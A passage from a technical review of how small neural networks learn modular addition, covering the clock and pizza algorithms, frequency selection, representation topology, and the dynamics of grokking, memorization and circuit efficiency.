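Their evidence from neurons supports the same conclusion. They trained networks with one to four layers, both transformers of Zhong and colleagues' design and simpler networks without attention. In the first layer, almost every neuron's input was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, both at the same frequency. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves of this form without losing accuracy. Later layers of the transformers also contained waves in a + b. This suggests that many deeper networks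 use the same ingredients as the circular ones, even if their embeddings fail the circularity test.

The line-like embeddings are harder to explain this way. A straight ramp isn't close to a single wave, since its strongest frequency accounts for only about 61% of its variation. A line could in principle support addition in another way. With p = 59, the ordinary sums 12 and 71 would fall at different points along the line, and later layers would have to map both to the answer 12. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to future work, so it is uncertain how many of them use a third algorithm.

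### How the starting weights select frequencies

The random starting weights also affect the outcome. Their clearest effect is on the frequencies a network uses, whichever algorithm it runs. The training procedure matters too, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examines how the learning rule affects the solution.

A randomly initialized embedding contains every frequency at roughly similar strength, but Ding and colleagues found that only three to five usually survive training. They trained 50 networks from each of 10 starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the training data. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. A frequency nearly always survived if they made it much stronger than the others before training, and rarely survived if they made it much weaker. Initial strength therefore helps determine which frequencies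 survive, although the strongest frequency at the start doesn't always survive.

The number of surviving frequencies depends on the network's design. Ding and colleagues found that more survive with longer embeddings. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses every available frequency, about p/2 of them. Adding a learned embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, which grows only with the logarithm of p. They don't know why training then results in fewer frequencies, but they prove that a handful is enough. For p = 59, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of giving every wrong answer a clock logit more than 0.4 below the correct one.

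He and colleagues explain the competition at the level of a single neuron. At the start, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are each a mixture of waves of all frequencies. For one frequency, let r be the size of the incoming wave, s the size of the outgoing wave, and D the mismatch between their phases. D is 0 when the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one, the relationship that lets ReLU neurons double an angle. While all the weights are small,

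dr/dt ≈ 2p · r · s · cos D

ds/dt ≈ p · r² · cos D

Meanwhile, the mismatch D shrinks towards zero, and it shrinks faster when the waves are larger. The better alignment in turn makes the waves grow faster. The equations for one frequency don't involve any other, so at this stage the frequencies compete only on how fast they grow and don't slow each other down.

A small lead in this race grows quickly. Suppose that two frequencies are perfectly aligned and that r is √2 times s, the ratio that the equations approach. The outgoing wave then follows

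s(t) = s₀ / (1 − 2p · s₀ · t)

where s₀ is its starting size. If one frequency starts 10% larger than the other, then by the time it has grown 100-fold the other has grown only 10-fold. A lead of 1.1 to 1 has become 11 to 1, and the neuron responds almost entirely to one frequency.

He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest phase mismatch wins with high probability. Their evidence that frequencies with a larger initial size have an advantage comes from simulations and numerical solutions of the equations. The proof assumes very small starting weights, training on every pair, and neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. For ReLU, they show that a neuron with one frequency leaks a little into multiples of that frequency, and that the leakage at the r-th multiple falls off as 1/r².

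This theory doesn't explain what decides between the clock and the pizza, because the logits of He and colleagues' network have the pizza's weakness whichever frequencies come to dominate. Zhong and colleagues' informal explanation is still the main one for the effect of attention and width.

He and colleagues also assume from the start that waves are the right description of the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives that description from the training data. For each value x of the first input, it tabulates how often each second input y occurs together with each answer z. In modular addition, the nonzero entries are those where z equals y + x. Multiplying a list of p numbers by this table shifts the list by x places and scales it by a constant. Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so the equations for early training separate into one set for each frequency.

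A frequency survives in a neuron only if it grows faster than weight decay shrinks it. In the experiments, the weights of most neurons shrank towards zero, while those of a few neurons grew and concentrated on one frequency.

The simplified equations were tested against real training from identical starting weights, using a network with 50 neurons and p = 7, which has only three frequencies. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. Guessing would succeed about a third of the time, so the result is encouraging, but it comes from a tiny network. The paper doesn't claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

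A neuron can finish training without settling on a frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) considers a network with a single ReLU neuron, trained on every pair without weight decay. The neuron starts out active for only one pair, 0 + 0, and its outgoing weights lower the logit of the correct answer. Training reduces this harm by reducing the neuron's activity, which reaches zero in a finite time. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on every input no longer affects the loss, so its weights stop changing. They are left with a spike at the number 0 that contains all frequencies equally. With p = 59, each of the 29 frequencies has about 3.4% of the total.

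The same kind of failure still occurs after small changes to the starting weights, so it has a positive probability under random initialization. An appendix adapted from a draft by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol describes a second failure, in which the neuron stays active and memorizes the answer to 0 + 0. The neuron's weights keep growing, but their pattern again approaches an equal mixture of all frequencies.

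These results are consistent with the proof by He and colleagues, because its squaring neurons don't switch off over any range of inputs. They show that modular addition alone doesn't force a ReLU neuron to specialize in one frequency. Their practical importance is less clear, because Memana doesn't estimate how likely the failures are, and a random start would rarely leave a neuron active for just one pair when p is large. The task also takes more than one neuron, and a wide network can tolerate some dead neurons if enough of the others find a frequency.

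## Are the clock and the pizza really two different algorithms?

Zhong and colleagues presented the clock and the pizza as two algorithms for the same task. If they are right, even the weak form of the universality hypothesis fails for something as simple as modular addition. McCracken and colleagues argue instead that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, which the clock and the pizza implement in different ways. Several of them went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, which concludes that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, "does not occur naturally in practice". Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

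### Adding with remainders

The proposed common algorithm takes its name from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies to a number that is a product of factors with no common divisor greater than 1, such as 12 = 3 × 4. In this example, we can identify any hour from 0 to 11 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4.

This gives another way to add 8 and 6 on a clock face. The numbers leave remainders of 2 and 0 when divided by 3, so their sum leaves 2. They leave remainders of 0 and 2 when divided by 4, so their sum also leaves 2. The hours that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so the answer is 2 o'clock.

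Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder. A wave of the right frequency can pick out a coset. On a clock face, a wave with k = 4 repeats every three hours, so it has the same height at 2, 5, 8 and 11. A wave with k = 3 repeats every four hours. If both waves peak at 2 and we add them, 2 o'clock scores 2 and no other hour scores more than 1. The clock algorithm scores its answers in this way, though the two frequencies in this example happen to divide 12.

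The primes 59 and 113 have no such factors, so the theorem doesn't help with them. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace cosets with approximate cosets, which are runs of neighboring numbers on a circle with frequency k. Neighbors on this circle differ by a fixed step d, where k × d is one more or one less than a multiple of p. For p = 59 and k = 17, the step is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. The numbers 5, 12 and 19 therefore form an approximate coset. They are spaced about 6 degrees apart on the circle, and a wave with k = 17 has almost the same height at all three.

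For 50 + 21 with p = 59, the answer is 12. The table shows which numbers are within two steps of 12 on each of Model A's three main circles.

| Frequency | Step | Numbers within two steps of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 57, 5, **12**, 19, 26 |
| 3 | 20 | 31, 51, **12**, 32, 52 |
| 44 | 4 | 4, 8, **12**, 16, 20 |

Only 12 appears in every row. A network adds scores that fall with distance from 12 on each circle, which has a similar effect to comparing the lists. Under the clock formula, 19 gets 0.99 at k = 17, but only 0.19 at k = 44 and −0.62 at k = 3, for a total of 0.56. The total for 12 is 3.

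The number of circles needed grows slowly with p. A wrong answer scores nearly as high as the correct one only if the two are close on every circle, and each extra random frequency reduces the chance of this by a roughly constant factor. Ruling out all p − 1 wrong answers therefore takes a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p. The formula of McCracken and colleagues gives about four frequencies for p = 59 and about eight for p = 4,013. The Chinese Remainder Theorem similarly splits a problem modulo n into at most log₂ n smaller ones, because n has at most log₂ n prime factors. In transformers trained on moduli from 7 to 4,013, the number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the curves for fixed and learned attention are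 nearly identical.

### How close is the match with trained networks?

The account rests on a model of individual neurons. A "simple neuron" has the input

cos(wₖa + φ) + cos(wₖb + ψ)

before ReLU, and its outgoing weights are proportional to cos(wₖc + φ + ψ). The phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b excite the neuron most. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but this adds little to the definition. A wave is always positive on a run of neighbors, and an approximate coset can be of any length up to the whole circle. The important claim is the empirical one, that trained neurons are close to simple.

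The main evidence for it is that McCracken and colleagues could usually replace first-layer neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. However, clock and pizza networks both get every answer right, so a replacement could turn one into the other without changing the accuracy.

The simple neuron has only one frequency, which may matter for distinguishing the clock from the pizza. In the pizza network that Yip and colleagues studied, the clock-like logits came from a second, weaker frequency. McCracken and colleagues also saw secondary frequencies in narrower networks, and found that they faded as width increased. The simple neuron therefore describes wide networks well, but is less complete as a description of networks as small as Models A and B.

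The exact shape of the wave may not be essential either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from square waves, which jump between two values, also reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows.

The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is looser than the name suggests. In the theorem, one remainder isn't enough to identify the answer. If an hour has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, there are still four possibilities. But when p is prime, a single circle gives every number its own position. McCracken and colleagues note that a network can solve the task with one frequency, although this is rare because the margins are poor. Adding circles therefore improves the margins, but it doesn't supply missing information the way adding remainders does. Larger models may actually split numbers into remainders, since Goodfire's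 *a geometric calculator* describes neurons in the language model Llama that specialize in remainders after division by 2 or 5.

If networks tend towards the theorem, they might prefer frequencies that give exact cosets whenever the modulus has factors. McCracken and colleagues found this preference in networks trained with a modulus of 66, but not with 91, which is 7 × 13. Across 100,000 runs without attention, those networks used all frequencies about equally often, as they did with the prime 89. The comparison can't be much of a test, because McCracken and colleagues count both outcomes in their favor. They take the preference as evidence that networks tend towards something like the theorem, and its absence as evidence that networks do the same thing for prime and composite moduli.

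### Discs and tori

Even if the clock and the pizza share one abstract algorithm, they could still implement it with different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* tries to rule this out by examining the neurons' inputs.

The method takes all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and records their inputs for every pair (a, b). If there are 100 such neurons, each pair becomes a point in 100 dimensions, and the 3,481 points form a shape. The shape shows what information about the two numbers reaches the neurons.

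For simple neurons, the possible shapes follow from a standard trigonometric identity, which turns a neuron's input into

cos φ · cos wₖa − sin φ · sin wₖa + cos ψ · cos wₖb − sin ψ · sin wₖb

Suppose first that every neuron has the same phase for both numbers, so that φ = ψ. The input becomes

cos φ · (cos wₖa + cos wₖb) − sin φ · (sin wₖa + sin wₖb)

Only the two sums in brackets depend on the pair, and they are twice the midpoint's coordinates. So every neuron receives only the pizza's midpoint, however many neurons there are, and the pairs fill a flat disc.

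If φ and ψ are independent, the four cosines and sines remain separate, so the neurons receive the position of a on one circle and the position of b on another. The set of all such pairs of positions is a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four-dimensional space.

Adding the two positions flattens the torus into the disc and loses information. On the circle with k = 1, the numbers 50 and 21 are almost opposite each other, so their sum is only 0.05 from the center of a disc of radius 2. On the torus, every pair is the same distance from the center, about 1.41, so no pair has a weak signal.

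The clock would produce a third shape. If attention has already added the angles, the neurons receive only the cosine and sine of wₖ(a+b). All 59 pairs with the same answer then fall on one point, and the 59 points, one for each answer, form a circle. Simple neurons can't produce this circle, because their inputs contain no products of a quantity that depends on a and one that depends on b. This is the theoretical basis for saying that the clock doesn't occur. But the theorem assumes simple neurons, which rules out the clock's multiplication from the start, so experiments are needed to find out whether real networks multiply.

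### Tests on the published models and on new ones

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one group of neurons in each of the two models that Zhong and colleagues had published, with k = 17 in the pizza model and k = 21 in the clock model. In both groups, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs. In a network that concatenates the two embeddings instead of adding them, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

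The figure of 99% excludes a torus but not the clock, because a circle also lies in two dimensions. The plots are more informative, since they show that the pairs fill a disc in both models, including the one that was supposed to be a clock. The neurons in both models were also most active when a was close to b, which is the pattern the pizza's midpoint would cause.

These are single groups of neurons in two networks, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained many networks of their own and counted the holes in the shapes. They used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, in that order. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). The networks had one, two or three layers, with 100 random seeds for each design.

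In the first layer, networks with fixed attention, networks with learned attention, and simpler networks that add the two embeddings without attention all mostly formed discs. Networks that concatenate the embeddings formed a torus. In later layers and in the logits, all four designs moved towards a circle, which is the shape of the answers. Networks with learned attention had slightly fewer discs during this shift.

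The software that counts holes tends to miss small ones. Some logits appeared to be discs, but every case that the researchers checked by hand was a ring with a small hole. A first-layer clock would have a large hole, so the software probably didn't miss many of them. Hole counts also can't reveal subtler differences, such as how unevenly a network stretches a disc, because stretching doesn't add a hole.

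The largest experiment used 703 networks for each of the four designs. The researchers recorded the pair (a, b) at which each neuron was most active. This pair lies on the diagonal a = b if the neuron's two phases are equal. In networks that add the embeddings, the pairs lay exactly on the diagonal. In networks with fixed or learned attention, they clustered around it, with more spread under learned attention. In networks that concatenate the embeddings, they were scattered over the whole torus.

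The torus explains why the concatenating networks that Zhong and colleagues trained had such high distance irrelevance even though they had no attention. The construction with independent phases in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* is another example of the torus.

### Differences that remain

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the designs by maximum mean discrepancy, which estimates from samples how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The table gives this discrepancy between learned attention and each of the other designs for two measures of where neurons are most active and for the two scores that Zhong and colleagues introduced.

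| What was measured | Learned vs fixed attention | Learned attention vs adding | Learned attention vs concatenating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair at which a neuron is most active | 0.034 | 0.124 | 0.172 |
| Distance of that pair from a = b | 0.071 | 0.389 | 0.570 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.211 | 0.727 | 1.109 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.773 | 0.984 | 1.256 |

In every row, learned attention is closer to fixed attention than to either of the other designs, which supports the view that the supposed clocks and pizzas are closely related. Every difference in the table is statistically significant, but with this many samples even a trivial difference would be. Still, the difference in gradient symmetricity is large, at 0.773.

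The values also need careful reading because they reflect how easily one can tell two groups apart rather than how far apart their scores are. Networks that add their embeddings have a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1 by design. A group of networks that all scored 0.99 would be easy to separate from them, although the two groups would hardly differ in practice. *On the geometry and topology of representations* draws conclusions from these numbers that are hard to reconcile. Its main text calls the adding networks and both kinds of transformer nearly the same, while an appendix describes the transformers as far from vector addition.

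According to the same paper's appendix, some first-layer neurons in networks with learned attention receive an additional wave in a + b, the kind of term that requires multiplication. The appendix describes attention as a nonlinearity too weak to give every neuron such a term. This fits the network Nanda and colleagues studied, where attention multiplied at only two of the five frequencies. Multiplication, the clock's characteristic step, therefore does occur in trained networks, but as a minor part of the computation. The phrase "does not occur naturally" fairly describes a pure clock in these experiments, but it is an overstatement if it means that attention never multiplies.

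The evidence about Model B still conflicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer from the activity of its neurons that its logits must depend on a − b, but Zhong and colleagues found no clear dependence of this kind when they measured the complete logits and the accuracy on a single circle. Something between the neurons and the logits may cancel the pattern. The doubled frequency that Yip and colleagues found can do this, and the neurons with an extra wave in a + b might too, but nobody seems to have tested either explanation on Model B.

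Gradient symmetricity could also differ because it relies on small changes to an embedding, and a changed embedding no longer corresponds to an actual number. Two networks could send the same midpoint to their neurons for all 3,481 real pairs and still respond differently to these artificial inputs, since changing an embedding alters the attention shares in only one of them. This might explain why Models A and B have such similar discs but gradient symmetricity scores of 99% and 33%.

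The 703 networks were also trained differently from those in the original experiment. Zhong and colleagues trained on all their examples at once with strong weight decay, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained in batches of 59 with a different form of weight decay at much smaller settings. They also used different learning rates and weight decay for fixed and learned attention, so some of the differences in the table may come from training rather than from attention. This problem doesn't affect the discs they found in the published models, so that small test is more relevant to the dispute than its size suggests.

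### Which level of description?

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "algorithm". Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues used it to mean the computation a circuit performs at one frequency. McCracken and colleagues use it to mean the strategy of the whole network. They compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a web of links that programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. They also place the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves, and two networks that match at that level can still use different algorithms.

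The two sides also use different criteria to identify a pizza. Zhong and colleagues define it by the factor |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)| in the logits, and say explicitly that they treat this output pattern as decisive rather than the circuit that produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at the input to the first layer of neurons. A network can therefore be a pizza by one criterion and a clock by the other. One example is the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, which has pizza neurons and clock-like logits. Model B may be another.

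At a fairly abstract level, the clock and pizza networks share an algorithm. They place the numbers on a few circles, give each answer a score that peaks at the correct one, and add the scores from all the circles. The similarity is substantial, because a network could instead have stored a table of answers or placed the numbers along a line. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses "the same algorithm" in roughly this sense, for networks that share a Fourier-based computation. But it also reports that its networks do not use the pizza algorithm, which it still treats as an alternative. The view that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm has not become standard.

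*On the geometry and topology of representations* suggests an even broader unity, in which all four designs carry out the same map from a torus to a circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

The first two coordinates are the cosine and sine for a, and the other two are those for b, so the map consists of the clock's identities for adding angles. It is also modular addition, written for points on circles. Any network that starts with circles and answers correctly must carry out this map in some form, so we learn little about how a network computes its answers from the fact that it shares this map with another.

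A concatenating network follows a different procedure from one that averages the two positions first and then has to handle a midpoint near the center. It keeps the positions separate until its neurons combine them. By this standard, the clearest pair of distinct algorithms in the dispute is the disc and the torus, rather than the clock and the pizza, the pair that Zhong and colleagues named. Fixed and learned attention differ in degree. Both mostly send midpoints to their neurons, and learned attention adds a small amount of multiplication.

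A difference of degree can still matter for predicting a network's behavior. We can't predict from the abstract description which sums a damaged network will get wrong. With only one circle left, Model A failed at particular differences between the two inputs, and Model B did not. One description could cover both models in a list of what networks tend to learn, but an engineer who planned to prune them would need a separate description of each.

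## How can a network fit its training data perfectly without learning the rule?

The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed memorized the answers to its roughly 3,830 training pairs within about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its accuracy on the other 8,940 or so pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

Telling a memorizing network from one that has learned the rule is much easier than telling a clock network from a pizza network. The first two have equal accuracy only on the training data, so a few held-out pairs are enough to tell them apart.

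In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this delayed rise and named it grokking. Their best-known example is a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97 from half of all the equations. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its held-out accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again, so anyone who followed the common practice of stopping training when held-out loss rises would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

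The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task with permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained networks on 25% to 30% of the equations and found that each cut of 1% lengthened the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Five such cuts would make it five to eight times longer. Networks trained on the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 did not generalize within the available training time, even with 95% of the equations.

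### Restricted and excluded loss

Judging by accuracy, nothing happens between epoch 1,400 and epoch 10,000. Nanda and colleagues found steady change in this period by working backwards from the finished network, whose logits consist almost entirely of waves at five key frequencies. They split the logits of earlier versions of the network into waves and calculated two additional losses:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything except the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the circuit for adding already works, whatever else the network computes.
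- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can still answer those pairs from memory.

Excluded loss assumes that memorized answers have no periodic pattern. If so, the logits produced by memorization should be spread over all frequencies, and removing five frequencies should leave them mostly intact. The two measures divide training into three phases.

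| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network comes to depend on the key frequencies for pairs it used to answer from memory. The training loss doesn't show this change because the adding circuit takes over as the memorized answers fade. Held-out accuracy stays low because what remains of the memorized solution still adds arbitrary amounts to the logits of pairs outside the training set. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy rose earlier than it did in the intact network. The sudden jump in the intact network's accuracy therefore comes from removing this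 interference, after the adding circuit has already formed.

Weight decay probably drives both later phases. The sum of the squared weights falls gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per epoch, so a weight that no longer helps reduce the loss halves in about 700 epochs. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose and the network never generalized.

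Four more networks with different starting weights went through the same phases. All of them finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but the later phases began at different times. Restricted and excluded loss can't predict those times, and both require the key frequencies, which researchers know only after training. Nanda and colleagues got similar curves without knowing the key frequencies by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest resulting loss.

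### Circuit efficiency

It isn't obvious why training would replace a solution that is already right on every training pair. The explanation begins with the fact that training minimizes loss, which continues to fall after accuracy reaches 100%. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log(e^(correct logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all answers)

Suppose there are 113 possible answers and all the wrong ones have the same logit. The loss is about 0.005 when the correct answer's logit is 10 higher than the others, and about 0.0000002 when it is 20 higher. Increasing this gap therefore keeps reducing the loss, but it generally requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

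*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) defines a circuit's efficiency as how large a logit it produces for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). If the circuit for adding is more efficient than the one for memorizing, training can keep the logits just as large with a lower weight penalty by strengthening the adding circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

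For generalization to be delayed, the generalizing circuit must be both more efficient and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of two fixed lookup tables that were both correct on the training data. On held-out data, the generalizing table was correct and the memorizing table was confidently wrong. Training could adjust only the strength of each table. The memorizing table needed twice the norm to produce the same logits, which made its penalty four times as large, but its starting values let it grow faster. It dominated at first, and the generalizing table began to replace it around step 2,500. When Varma and colleagues made the generalizing table less efficient, it never grew. When they let both tables grow at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce a grokking curve, but not that they cause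 it in real networks.

Whether adding is more efficient than memorizing should depend on the size of the dataset. If we add one more pair to the training data, a circuit that adds already gets it right, but a circuit that memorizes has to store another answer, which takes more weight. The weight needed to memorize therefore grows with the data, while the weight needed to add stays the same. With only a handful of pairs, memorizing probably takes less weight. There should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Training should eventually favor the rule above that size and the memorized list below it.

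Varma and colleagues trained separate networks to memorize or to generalize, so that they could measure the weight norm each requires. They trained some networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn. They trained others on large datasets and checked that waves of the form cos wₖ(a+b−c) accounted for more than 95% of the size of their logits. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logit, while the generalizing networks did not. The comparison covered different random seeds and strengths of weight decay.

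This is good evidence for the trend, but results varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorizers were more efficient than some generalizers. Random answers may also make memorizing real sums look less efficient than it is. A network memorizing real sums can store one answer for both a + b and b + a, which it can't do with random answers.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) extends the argument to the length of the delay. If weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant fraction at each step, the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between their size when the network memorizes and when it generalizes. With the modulus 97, the delay was about 3.5 times longer for multiplication than for addition, and the ratio was also larger. There was no delay on a task where the two solutions had no such gap in size. The difference between addition and multiplication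 is still surprising because, as Power and colleagues point out, multiplication modulo a prime p is, apart from zero, the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Suppose a network has learned to add, and we continue training it on a small subset of the pairs it already answers correctly. If the subset is smaller than the critical dataset size, memorizing it is more efficient than adding, so further training should destroy the rule. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

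Varma and colleagues trained networks to 100% accuracy on the full dataset for p = 113, then continued training them on subsets of seven sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each size. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the pairs left out fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. This drop happened sharply below a critical subset size, which was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. They had predicted this because the critical size should depend only on how the memorizing and generalizing circuits compare. The networks lost their accuracy without training on any new examples, which are a common cause of forgetting.

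Near the critical dataset size, a network might also settle on a mixture of the two circuits and generalize only partly, which is called semi-grokking. The efficiency account allows this but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking in 200 runs from random starting weights, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six runs clearly ended that way, including one with a held-out accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before changing. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%.

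Six runs out of 200 is modest support for a lasting balance, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more time. If a network is still memorizing when training stops, its training set isn't necessarily below the critical size. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking within 40,000 epochs when they trained on 20% of the pairs, or about 2,550, but some networks trained on fewer pairs generalized after millions of epochs.

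The critical size also depends on a network's history. With about 2,000 pairs, one network trained from scratch reached around 70% held-out accuracy. Networks that had already learned to add kept about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

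Some other results are harder to reconcile with the claim that the strength of weight decay doesn't matter. For p = 53, Nanda and colleagues trained networks on about 840 pairs, and the networks never generalized with weight decay set to 1 but did with it set to 5. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, all with the same 368 training pairs but with different learning rates and weight decay. Among its examples, a network with weight decay of about 0.00003 only memorized, one with about 0.0001 grokked, and one with about 0.001 learned the training data and then lost it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* likewise treats weight decay as a threshold for waves to form in the weights. The memorizing runs are consistent with the efficiency account if they would have generalized with more training, but none of these experiments shows that they would have.

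### Memorizing and generalizing neurons in one network

So far, the two circuits have been visible only through their effects on the logits. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) separated them neuron by neuron in *To Grok or Not to Grok*. They replaced some of the training answers with random ones, so a network could reach 100% training accuracy only by memorizing exceptions to the rule.

In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network on half of all pairs and corrupted 35% of the answers. Without weight decay, it reached nearly 100% on both the corrupted training data and the held-out pairs. It had learned the rule and memorized the exceptions. To find out where each was, Doshi and colleagues measured how close each neuron's weights were to a single wave. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of the different frequencies in a list of weights, the measure is

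sum of s⁴ / (sum of s²)²

A neuron's score is high when one frequency dominates and low when its strength is spread evenly across frequencies. The neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As neurons were removed starting from the lowest scores, the network stopped reproducing the corrupted answers but remained accurate on held-out pairs. When removal started from the highest scores, it stopped following the rule but still reproduced the corrupted answers.

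With enough weight decay, nearly all the neurons became wave-like. Training accuracy then fell from 100% to about 65%, because the network gave the true sums for pairs whose training answers were wrong. This fits the efficiency account, since weight decay removed the part of the network that stored answers one by one. The run without weight decay shows that a network can have near-perfect held-out accuracy and still contain a large memorizing circuit.

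### Grokking without weight decay

The same run is hard to reconcile with Varma and colleagues' explanation, because the network learned the rule without weight decay to favor efficient solutions. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, but the division network in their best-known example also learned the rule without it, according to an appendix to their paper.

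Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other constraint, perhaps because they trained for only 40,000 steps, whereas Power and colleagues trained for a million. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares never led to grokking. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this penalty favors using few neurons, whereas the adding circuit uses many. If so, the circuit is efficient only by some measures.

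Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, slightly favors efficient circuits even without weight decay, and that weight decay strengthens this effect. This would explain why grokking can still happen without weight decay but is usually slower. The conjecture is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it.

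### How model size affects the race

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small transformers learning modular division do not always memorize their training data first, even when they have enough room to do so. By training on random answers, they estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, half of the problems have 6,328 answers of about 6.8 bits each, or about 43,000 bits in total, so a network with about 55,000 parameters should have room for them. Some networks well above this size generalized at once, without a separate memorizing phase.

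Song and Ye explain this as a race between two learning times. The generalizing time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% held-out accuracy on division. The memorizing time is the number it needs to reach 99% training accuracy on an equally large set of random answers. The memorizing time depends mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the data fill:

memorizing time ≈ 12 · e^(11.1 f)

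By this formula, a network needs about 37 epochs if the data fill a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 if they fill half. Larger networks both memorize the data and learn the rule faster, but memorization speeds up more with size. Small networks therefore learn the rule before they can memorize the data, while larger ones memorize first and then grok.

Song and Ye used the size at which the two times were equal to predict the smallest size at which all ten seeds would show a delay. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the predictions were typically about 48% too large. They also predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, because larger primes bring more data to memorize. They found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. Nanda and colleagues had seen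 something similar at p = 401, where networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalized immediately.

This supports the efficiency account's claim that the delay comes from slower learning of the rule. It doesn't test efficiency itself, since neither learning time involves measuring weight norm. Song and Ye acknowledge that the generalizing time may also include some memorizing.

The effect of size probably varies with the design of the network. In Song and Ye's fitted formula, doubling the number of parameters roughly halves the generalizing time. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) examined 384 configurations of simpler networks without attention. Doubling their width made generalization only about 1.2 times faster, while doubling the data made it about four times faster. Kataria's formula has no critical dataset size at which the time becomes infinite,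 so if Varma and colleagues are right, it can't hold for very small datasets.

### Late collapse of held-out accuracy

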